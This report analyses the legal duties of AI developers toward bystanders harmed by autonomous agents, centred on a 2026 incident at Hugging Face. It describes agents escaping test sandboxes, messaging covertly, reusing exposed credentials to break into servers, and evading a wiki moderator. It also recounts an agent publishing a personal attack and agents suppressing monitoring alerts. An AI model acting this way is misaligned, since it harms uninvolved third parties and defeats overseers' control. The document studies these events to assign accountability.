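# What AI developers owe bystanders harmed by autonomous agents

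## Who counts as a bystander, and what happened at Hugging Face

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little or no human approval of each step. These actions can harm people who never chose to use the agent. Agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, have entered a company's servers, overwhelmed a volunteer's website with thousands of posts, and put other people's pictures online.

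What an AI developer owes the people and organisations its agents harm depends partly on the law and partly on fair practice. Victims can usually be compensated with money, but they may have more use for prompt notice of the incident, the record of what the agent did, or technical help with the clean-up. Some will mainly want a court order forbidding a repeat.

### The parties, and why a contract matters

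An agent's developer is the company that builds its underlying model. The deployer puts the agent into service, and the user sets it a task. If a travel firm builds a booking agent on an OpenAI model and a traveller tells it to find a hotel, OpenAI is the developer, the firm is the deployer and the traveller is the user. One company can hold all three roles, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it ran its own models on its own machines and gave them test problems to solve. The harm therefore didn't involve any customer's instructions.

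A bystander is a person or organisation that is harmed by an AI agent and has no contract covering that harm with the agent's developer, deployer or user. A bystander may still have dealings with these parties that are unrelated to the harm. OpenAI, for example, was a customer of Hugging Face, the platform on which AI researchers share models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report, published on 26 August 2026, that it first contacted Hugging Face about the break-in as a customer, to find out whether its own data was safe. Some contract therefore existed, and whether it covers an intrusion by the customer's agents depends on its terms. Online platforms commonly prohibit unauthorised access in their contracts, and such a clause could give Hugging Face a contract claim alongside any other. Hugging Face is still a bystander for the purposes of this report, though not a perfect example,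 because it never agreed to be the target of a security test and nothing suggests that its prices allowed for that risk.

A contract matters because it lets people settle in advance who will bear a risk. Suppose a test has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 million loss, so the expected loss is $10,000, and better isolation costing $4,000 would remove the danger. If the loss would fall on a customer who understands the risk, that customer will pay up to $10,000 more for a safe test, so the developer has reason to spend the $4,000. If the loss would fall on a stranger, the developer saves $4,000 by doing nothing, and neither the developer nor the customer bears the expected loss. Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) argues that parties who can bargain easily tend to reach the arrangement that is worth most to them jointly, wherever the law first places the loss. A bystander cannot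 bargain, because it usually doesn't know about the agent until the damage has happened.

Customers have only a limited advantage over bystanders. Most click through standard terms that the developer wrote, and those terms often cap what the developer will pay. But customers can at least read the terms, buy insurance, choose a competitor or go without. Bystanders have none of these options, although a liability cap in someone else's contract does not ordinarily bind them.

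### Tort in outline

An injured party who has no contract to rely on would mainly sue in tort, which covers civil wrongs, other than breach of contract, for which a court can order a remedy. Examples include trespass, negligence and defamation. In England, Australia and the United States, judges built most of this law case by case, and each American state has its own version. Germany and France reach many of the same results through their civil codes. A rule from California may therefore not apply in New South Wales, which is a problem when agents in one country access servers in many others.

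Writers on tort usually give it three aims. The first is repair, which philosophers call corrective justice. Whoever wrongfully causes a loss should make it good to the person who suffered it. The second is deterrence. A developer that expects to pay $10,000 in damages has a reason to spend $4,000 on isolation. A fine of the same size would give it the same reason, even if the victim received none of the money. The third is to spread losses. A bill of $1 million can close a small firm, but a large developer or an insurer can divide it among thousands of customers or policyholders. This argument applies even if the developer took every reasonable care.

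The aims of repairing losses, spreading them and deterring harm often lead to the same judgment, but agents produce cases in which they lead to different ones. A volunteer who spends a weekend deleting agents' posts has lost little money, so compensation would cost little and there is hardly any loss to spread. If the same agents did this to a hundred websites, the case for deterrence would be much stronger than any one volunteer's claim.

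The main remedy is damages, money the defendant pays the claimant. The usual measure is the sum that puts the claimant, as nearly as money can, where it would have been without the wrong. In British law this measure goes back to *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Company* (1880), a Scottish dispute over coal that a company had dug from under someone else's land. Many American states also allow punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish especially bad conduct. The other main remedy is an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Disobeying one is contempt of court. In the United States the claimant must usually show that money alone would not be enough to get an injunction, which is easier when the harm is likely to recur. For either remedy the claimant must prove what happened, and when an agent caused the harm, much of the evidence may be on the developer's computers.

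### The incident of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face began with a routine internal test at OpenAI. The company was running its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that academics at the University of California, Berkeley developed to measure whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on 21 July, that it had left out the filters it uses in its public products because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct access to the internet.

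Many of the problems may have had no solution that the models could reach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them, and that these accounted for 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They found ways to exchange messages inside OpenAI's network, got onto the internet, and searched outside services for anything related to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later counted 1,206 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages this way. Over 700 of them took part in the attack, according to the summary of METR's findings in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*. The agents ran on two models. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. The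 other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to the public.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July. Two days later, one of them collected the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users, which were already exposed online, and shared them with the other agents. The main intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI found that by the end, agents had run their own code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, taken full control of at least one server, and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They had also obtained keys to the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They made a change in a private repository, but it never reached a released product.

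Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself. When it told the public on 16 July, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attacker running on a model the company could not identify. The investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the material, so they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own machines.

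An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network went off on 19 July, though Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported earlier signs. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, contacted Hugging Face and connected the activity to the breach. OpenAI's first announcement, the next day, credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. This is accurate only in a narrow sense, because the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and came three days after Hugging Face had gone public and six days after the main intrusion ended.

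On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had also entered four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the incident. They used one account to relay their traffic and another to store data, and they only read the other two.

### What was lost

Neither company's account of the incident includes any injuries or physical damage to machines. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets, and verified that the packages it distributes were clean. It later reconstructed roughly 17,600 agent actions, most of them failed attempts. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, the company concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. All five apparently related to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, an older test by the same Berkeley group.

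One harm was the loss of confidentiality. Private code left the company, and agents copied some rows of private test data into a public dataset. A test is less useful once its contents circulate, so whoever built the test datasets may also have been harmed, which would make them bystanders too.

The larger and more certain harm was the extra work. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the stolen credentials and then began replacing others as a precaution. It hired outside forensic specialists, reported the matter to the police and had teams working around the clock. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts, which gave a little of the work to people the agents had never touched. The disclosure does not include a figure for what all this work cost.

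The intrusion did not improve OpenAI's test results. By its own account, the agents already had the correct answers to most of their problems and kept going because they had misjudged how the test was scored.

### Five test cases

Five cases cover most of what agents have done to outsiders, and Hugging Face is the clearest. The company has its own security staff, the intrusion was documented, and the clean-up cost it money. The other four are harder, each for a different reason.

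Another possible bystander is **the account holder whose exposed password the agents used**. From 9 to 13 July, agents kept stolen credentials and other material in an account at a storage service that OpenAI names only as "Organization 1". The password, or its equivalent, was already public. OpenAI found no effect on the service beyond the use of that one account, and the holder may have suffered no loss that a court would value in money. But Hugging Face's investigators found the same account while they were still looking for an unknown attacker, so its owner could have looked like a suspect for a few days. If the holder left the password exposed, there is also the question of the holder's own carelessness.

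The agents used a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for the attack. This customer's account is sometimes counted among those that agents opened with exposed credentials, as OpenAI's July update seems to do, but it does not belong there. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the customer had set up an interface through which anyone on the internet could run code, and OpenAI's August report also says that it required no login. A court might well treat exposing a credential differently from giving the public access without one.

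**The website operator who must remove agents' posts** did not suffer a break-in. DseWiki is a largely dormant German wiki about programming that anyone may edit. Over roughly two months in early summer 2026, agents from a separate set of OpenAI training runs used it to pass each other answers and tips. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the first posts to 24 May and their removal by a human moderator to 2 June. From 16 June, agents made some 13,000 edits in a week, and could write faster than one person could delete. When the moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents created backup copies with names that started with "ZZZ". eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* notes that Fortune (2026) put the total at more than 15,000 edits, while the researchers who uncovered the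 activity suspected about 17,000.

Other operators had milder problems of the same kind. Fortune (2026) reported, two days after its first article, that a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher had received close to 30 edits. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found edits by OpenAI's agents that broke its rules for bots, along with failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, says the foundation thinks the agents may have contributed to disruptions of its sites. OpenAI calls this kind of activity "agent spam". It costs operators mostly unpaid time, and agents can cause that loss without bypassing any security.

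**Services Australia**, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, is a bystander whose restricted files an agent opened. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website for statistical reports. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) relays the government's announcement that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August and wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. In that email, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no sign that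 the agent reached patient records or personal information. Three other Australian public bodies were affected, and they are among the more than 100 organisations OpenAI had notified by 26 September, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*.

Whether this was a break-in is in dispute. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code sent visitors to a part of the server that required no password. On that evidence, the agent may have gone only where the site directed it. The emails, which became public two months afterwards, make this explanation harder to fully accept. OpenAI reported a security vulnerability to the agency, and the agency's staff confirmed on 15 September that one existed. The server could have had both an area open to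 anyone and a real vulnerability behind it. The agent's logs would probably settle this, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when Martin wrote. The portal was offline by then, so the people who used its statistics had also lost access to them there.

The last case is **the person shown in an image that agents posted online**. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that the data included more than 50 images from ChatGPT users. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reported that the count at the time was 53 instances, that the agents had posted them on image-hosting sites as unlisted links, and that OpenAI had got most of the content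 removed. Unlisted links do not appear in a public index, but anyone who has one can open the image.

This is a borderline case because the user and the person pictured may be different people. The user accepted OpenAI's terms when opening an account, including terms on what the company may do with uploads. Any claim the user has starts from that contract, so the user is probably not a bystander. A friend or child in the user's photograph agreed to nothing, and the user could not sign away their rights just by clicking "accept". If the friend also has a ChatGPT account, the answer again depends on whether that contract covers the harm, and terms about a person's own uploads do not obviously cover a picture someone else uploaded.

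There may also be no such person. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked* reports that OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated. Anyone who did appear in one would be unlikely to find out unless OpenAI or the user who uploaded it told them.

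## Whose act it is when an agent does harm

A bystander who sues has to name a defendant. An AI agent cannot be that defendant, even if it caused the harm, because it is not a legal person. It cannot owe anyone a duty, appear in court or pay a judgment. Attribution assigns legal responsibility for the agent's action to a person or company.

Existing law offers a bystander several ways to hold a company liable for an attack by an agent that no human told to attack. The doubt is mostly about which of them fits and how much the bystander has to prove. Three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, overstated the gap by writing that nobody was quite sure who is responsible for such an agent.

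### Routes from the agent to a company

The claimant's simplest option is to sue over what people at the company did before the harm, rather than over the agent's act. The claim can cover how they designed and tested the agent, what access they gave it and how closely they watched it. A claim against OpenAI would be about its decisions to leave out its usual filters and to rely on a sandbox that the agents could escape. The claimant would have to prove that those decisions were careless.

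Another approach treats the agent as a tool, and its acts as those of whoever uses it. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law American courts often follow, took this view of software in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). In agency law, an "agent" is a person who acts on someone else's behalf. A comment in the Restatement explains that a computer program cannot be an agent in this sense and is only an instrument of the people who use it, even when it malfunctions in ways they did not expect. A tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar result in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that bereavement fares could be claimed after the flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered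 the airline to pay about C$800.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, seems to take a similar view. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, he dismissed the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result that nobody foresaw.

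The tool view settles whose act it was, but not whether the act was wrongful. If a tort requires carelessness or intent, the claimant still has to show that a person was careless or had the required intent. The view is also harder to apply to a developer that supplied the agent to somebody else, because the developer was not using it.

The law on employers looks more promising for bystanders. In England and the United States, vicarious liability makes an employer liable for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every care. If a delivery driver runs a red light and injures a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the delivery firm without showing that it trained the driver badly. The usual reasons for the rule are that the firm profits from the work, directs it and can insure against the risk. These reasons apply about as well to a company that runs agents,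 and Anat Lior argued in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020) for extending the rule to AI by analogy.

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, rejected the analogy between AI systems and employees for English law. Its *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, dealt with harms that nobody causes deliberately. As Mishcon de Reya explains the reasoning in *AI and liability* (2026), vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's liability. When a firm's driver is liable to an injured cyclist, the firm answers for the driver. An AI system is not a person and cannot be liable, so the firm has no liability to take over.

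Mandagere (2026) notes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that an employer can still be vicariously liable if an employee's negligence led to the harm the AI did. An engineer might, for example, have carelessly left a sandbox open. But the bystander then has to find that engineer's mistake, while the cyclist only had to show that the driver ran the light.

The taskforce's final statement added an exception for "non-delegable" duties. Whoever owes such a duty stays responsible for the result, even if someone or something else does the work. Examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. Mishcon de Reya reports the taskforce's conclusion that an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm an AI system causes, even if it was not negligent in using the system. The exception will seldom help a bystander,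 because these duties mostly arise from a relationship of employment or care that a stranger doesn't have.

The statement does not bind any court, but judges may well adopt it. An English judge adopted the taskforce's earlier analysis of cryptoassets in *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), soon after it came out.

### California's AB 316

California's legislature ruled out one argument against attribution in Assembly Bill 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025 and which is now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, shows that Krell, who wrote the bill, had chatbots in mind, particularly cases in which, she said, AI had coaxed children into harming themselves. But the law covers much more, because it defines AI as a machine-based system with some level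 of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). That definition clearly includes an agent that enters a server.

According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This wording does not mention deployers, but a company that deploys an agent will normally have used or modified it.

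AB 316 therefore bars a company from arguing that it is not responsible because the agent chose its own course. OpenAI could not defeat a California claim by Hugging Face merely by showing that no employee told the agents to leave the sandbox.

The defendant may still raise any other defence, offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly to blame. AB 316 also creates no new right to sue and does not shift the burden of proof. A bystander who claims negligence must still show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss the law compensates. In its analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the old underlying rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

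*California eliminates the autonomous AI defense*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, calls the state's bar on that defense "narrow but targeted". The bar may turn out narrower than it looks. Defendants in California courts can no longer defend themselves by arguing that the agent acted by itself, but they can still argue that nobody could have expected an agent to do what it did, and much of the evidence for the two arguments would be the same.

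The provision on other people's fault matters for two of the borderline cases at Hugging Face. OpenAI could point to the account holders whose exposed credentials the agents used, and to the Modal customer whose open interface served as a base for the attack. Suppose Hugging Face lost $1 million and a jury put 10% of the blame on Modal's customer. In California, each party at fault is generally liable for the full economic loss, so Hugging Face could still collect $1 million from OpenAI, which could then seek $100,000 from the customer. If the jury instead put that 10% on Hugging Face, Hugging Face would receive $900,000. Blaming third parties would therefore mainly affect how the defendants split the loss, unless OpenAI cannot pay.

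### The problem of knowledge

A claimant in negligence does not have to show that anyone at the company knew what the agent was doing, but the laws against computer intrusion require knowledge. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and section 502 of California's Penal Code are criminal statutes that also let some victims sue. The main federal offences require that the defendant "intentionally" accessed a computer without authorisation. Section 502 requires the defendant to act "knowingly", although it covers causing a computer to be accessed as well as accessing it directly. A company does not break either law merely by releasing an agent carelessly.

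A California court may soon have to apply section 502 to agents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI there in September 2026, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems, and that employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

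The allegation about the agents is harder to turn into liability. A company has no mind of its own, so courts treat it as knowing what its officers and employees know. That rule covers human representatives, not software. Even if an agent wrote in its logs that a server belonged to someone else, a court would have to extend the rule to count that entry as the company's knowledge.

The closest precedent may be *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's highest court. A trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the court had to decide whether the program's owner knew the other side was making a mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew, from the writing of the program until the trades. The dispute was about contracts, and the program followed fixed rules, so the case is only an analogy. But a court taking the same approach would look at what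 OpenAI's engineers knew when they set up the test and while they ran it.

OpenAI says its staff did not link the agents to Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the main intrusion ended. The staff did know that they had left out the filters and that the test was meant to measure skill at breaking into software. So they knew the test was dangerous, but on this account they did not know during the main intrusion that the agents were inside another company's servers.

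California's lawsuit raises the same difficulty. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. If proved, this would show that OpenAI knew of a risk, which supports Bonta's claim that the company is a public nuisance better than it would support a claim for intrusion. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That complaint may be fair, but it also makes it harder to argue that the risk was unknown.

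American tort law treats a result as intended if the person was substantially certain that it would follow. A company would come close to meeting this standard if it repeated a test after agents had escaped from every earlier run, but not if it believed its sandbox would hold.

Wilful blindness is the other way to meet the requirement without direct knowledge. The US Supreme Court borrowed the idea from criminal law and defined it in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning of it. Recklessness is not enough. The defendant in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. An AI developer would be doing much the same if an engineer suspected that agents were reaching outside systems and told colleagues not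 to open the logs. Failing to read the logs of a thousand agents would normally be no more than careless.

LASST may be able to argue that OpenAI's staff thought an escape likely. Agents had been posting on DseWiki since May, and Axios reported warning signs inside the company weeks before the breach. It is not public how staff interpreted these signs. It looks harder to show that staff deliberately avoided finding out. According to Lotz, the acts LASST relies on include disabling the cyber guardrails and giving agents tasks they could not solve as intended. Both may have raised the risk, but neither was a way to avoid finding out about it. Internal messages could change this assessment if the case gets far enough for LASST to demand them.

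Each incident also weakens a developer's position. According to Boone, Bonta noted that OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If such agents later enter someone's servers, OpenAI will find it harder to say it thought this unlikely.

AB 316 doesn't solve the problem, because barring a defence doesn't relieve the claimant of having to prove that the developer knew. A state law also can't change what a federal statute requires, but Congress can. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy unveiled on 1 October, as a bill to make the companies behind agents liable when those agents hack into other people's systems. The bill would close the gap if it made companies liable whether or not anyone who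 worked there knew.

### Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

When different parties hold the three roles, each can blame the others. Suppose the travel firm's booking agent, while searching for a cheap room, gets into a hotel's private reservation system. The traveller asked only for somewhere to stay. The firm gave the agent its tools and permissions, and the developer trained the model that selected that action.

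*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes sorting such cases under American tort law by five factors that courts already use in disputes about people who work together: who controlled the methods, what the agent had authority to do, who relied on whom, what was foreseeable, and how far the agent deviated from its task. Reliance matters mainly when a person follows an AI system's advice, so it has little bearing on bystanders, who usually did not rely on the system.

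A court would use the logs to answer four questions about the step that did the harm. Did a human set an overall goal? Does a chain of sub-goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions? Did the agent cross a high-risk line, for example by affecting a third party or doing something irreversible, without asking for confirmation?

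If the chain connects the harmful act to the task the user authorised, the agent chose an unauthorised means to an authorised end. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The user is then not liable unless they controlled or approved the method, and responsibility moves to the developer or deployer that gave the agent such wide powers. In the reservation system example, the traveller would owe the hotel nothing, and the travel firm and the developer would argue about which of them should have limited the agent.

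If no chain connects the goal to the harm, the agent has replaced its task with a different one. Yao compares this to what the law calls a frolic, in which an employee abandons work for their own purposes and the employer does not have to pay for the harm. The user is again not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that let the agent drift so far from its task.

The UK taskforce divides responsibility in a broadly similar way for England and Wales. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable for the harm they cause. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable for uses that were unforeseeable or that others had not tested enough. But the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human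 input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the taskforce also thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse.

The taskforce's objection to treating software as an employee weakens Yao's scheme less than one would expect, because Yao uses the comparison to release the user and then bases the developer's liability on the developer's own design. A more serious weakness is that the whole method depends on logs, which the developer or deployer usually holds. Yao suggests that courts treat missing or selective logs as a sign of defective design and, if necessary, require the company that kept the logs to disprove its responsibility. Yao also acknowledges that the framework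 has not yet been tested against actual court decisions.

Developers don't regard the question as settled either. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned in a share prospectus that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents' actions under an uncertain legal framework. According to the Free Press Journal, the company could not say whether the law would treat an agent's actions as a product, a service or something else, or when those actions bind whoever deployed it. Anthropic also warned that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate". Such caps ordinarily don't bind bystanders.

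### Agents whose user or owner is unknown

Harm done during an internal test is the easiest to attribute. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for answers to a test that OpenAI had set, so under Yao's scheme the intrusion was an unauthorised means to an authorised end. Responsibility would therefore move from the user to the developer and deployer, but OpenAI held all three roles and would be responsible either way.

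The attack on Scott Shambaugh is a much harder case. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code contribution from an AI agent, which then wrote and published a blog post attacking him personally. Later that month, Shambaugh reported that the person running the agent had come forward anonymously. The agent therefore had an owner, but an unidentified one. According to Yao's summary, the operator had let the agent find bugs, propose fixes, reply to comments and blog with minimal prompting, and did not review the post before it was published.

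Yao treats the episode as a mixture of authorised work and drift, because the agent's task included blogging but not a personal attack. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer could bear the main responsibility if its system let the agent publish damaging claims without review. It is not obvious which company that would be, since the operator told Shambaugh they had switched between models from several providers, none of which would have seen everything the agent did.

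It might also be hard to hold the operator liable under English defamation law. Mishcon de Reya reports the taskforce's view that a person publishes an AI system's words if they "participated in, or authorised" the publication. This is more likely if they checked the text first, or deliberately used the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. A hobbyist who never read the post fits neither description well, though giving the agent permission to blog could still amount to authorisation.

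A victim in Shambaugh's position can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the website or hosting company to identify them. American courts don't grant this automatically. In *Krinsky v Doe 6* (2008), a California appeal court required a libel claimant to produce enough evidence to support each element of the claim before unmasking an anonymous writer. A libel claim must also concern a false statement of fact, and much of a personal attack may be opinion. All this costs money before the victim knows whether the person behind the agent can pay damages.

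Hugging Face was briefly in the same position, and learned whose agents had attacked it only because OpenAI got in touch.

An agent could also keep running after it loses any connection with its owner. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, imagines an agent called Lucy that someone starts in a laboratory or on a teenager's laptop. Lucy moves its money into a wallet that only it controls and copies itself to a rented server. Lopez writes that nobody has yet documented such a system, though existing technology would allow it. Whoever launched Lucy could still be legally liable for doing so carelessly, but that person may be hard to find and may have no money.

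One response is to make agents traceable. The Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service in November 2026 to help identify who is behind an agent, much as the domain name system helps identify who runs a website. The service will do little about agents that never register. Lopez proposes an "AI credit system" for agents that no longer belong to anyone. A poor credit record might discourage others from dealing with a harmful agent, but it would not by itself pay for the clean-up.

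The European Parliament considered a more radical answer in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to look into making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission did not take up the idea. Legal personality would let bystanders sue the agent itself, but that would help them only if the agent had assets or insurance. Otherwise, it could shield the people who launched the agent from liability and leave the victim with a judgment the agent couldn't pay.

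## Negligence: what reasonable care requires

A bystander who sues over what people at the company did, rather than over the agent's act, will usually sue in negligence. To succeed, the bystander must prove four things: the developer owed them a duty to take reasonable care, it breached that duty by taking less, the breach caused their loss, and the loss is of a kind that the law compensates.

Negligence law is hard to apply to agents because nobody chooses their individual steps. Negligence depends on foreseeability, or what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected beforehand. American courts consider it at three stages. To decide duty, most ask whether this kind of conduct puts people like the claimant at risk. To decide breach, they ask how likely and how serious the harm looked, because a greater risk calls for more care. To decide causation, they ask whether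 the harm was the kind that made the conduct careless. In the United States a judge decides duty and a jury usually decides breach and causation, while in England a judge almost always decides all three.

### Duty to a stranger

A bystander does not need a contract with the developer to sue for negligence. In *MacPherson v Buick* (1916), New York's highest court let a driver sue the manufacturer of his car after a defective wheel collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that if a product is dangerous when badly made, its maker owes a duty of care to the people who could foreseeably be hurt.

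Cardozo limited this idea in *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard knocked loose a passenger's parcel, which contained fireworks, and the explosion injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person standing there. William Andrews, who dissented, thought everyone owes care to everyone, and that the remoteness of the injury was a question of causation.

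American states still disagree about how courts should decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026) sorts their courts into three groups. Courts in Oregon, for example, in effect presume at the duty stage that the harm was foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but let strong policy reasons displace it. New York's courts look closely at the facts of each case, so a judge can end a claim before a jury hears it. California's Civil Code imposes a general duty of care. The state's supreme court held in *Cabral v Ralphs Grocery* (2011) that judges deciding whether to make an exception should consider the broad category of conduct, not the details of one accident.

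Abungu wants courts like New York's to decide by category whether a developer owes a duty of care when its agent injures someone. He gives the example of a critically ill heart patient who dies after a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves them down the list for surgery. Under the present approach, the developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen that particular error, and may win on that ground alone. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would find a duty whenever someone suffered personal injury through the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of the developer's agent. (A misaligned agent pursues something its developer did not intend.) The jury would then decide whether the developer took reasonable care and whether any carelessness caused the death, and the developer could still win on either question.

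Abungu argues that developers should not escape liability on the ground that a system's behaviour was unpredictable, because they chose to build systems that are hard to explain or predict in order to get better performance. Abungu considers the objection that unpredictability is a property of the technology and not a decision, and replies that developers could have used simpler, more transparent designs, such as decision trees. This reply is not very convincing, because a decision tree cannot do most of what an agent does. The real alternative was to build no agent at all, which is a better argument for making developers pay whether or not they were careless than for a duty to be careful. Abungu's argument works better for decisions about how to run a particular agent, such as what it can access and who monitors it, because a developer can change those and still have an agent.

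The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a different objection to removing foreseeability from duty. They argue that such a duty would not make anyone safer, because nobody can take precautions against what they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still limit liability under breach and causation. He also thinks the wider duty would help injured people get a hearing and might encourage developers to be more cautious in general.

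The proposal would do little for the bystanders in this report. Abungu limits it to personal injury because the law has long given people's bodies and minds more protection than their money. Hugging Face lost working time and confidentiality, and the operator of DseWiki lost evenings. Of the bystanders in the five test cases, only the person in a posted image might have a personal injury claim, and only if the exposure caused a psychological injury.

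### How much care is reasonable

A developer breaches its duty if, given what it knows or should know, it takes less care than a reasonable developer would. The claimant doesn't need to show that anyone could have foreseen the exact harm. Abungu repeats an example from the torts scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They were equally careless, because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

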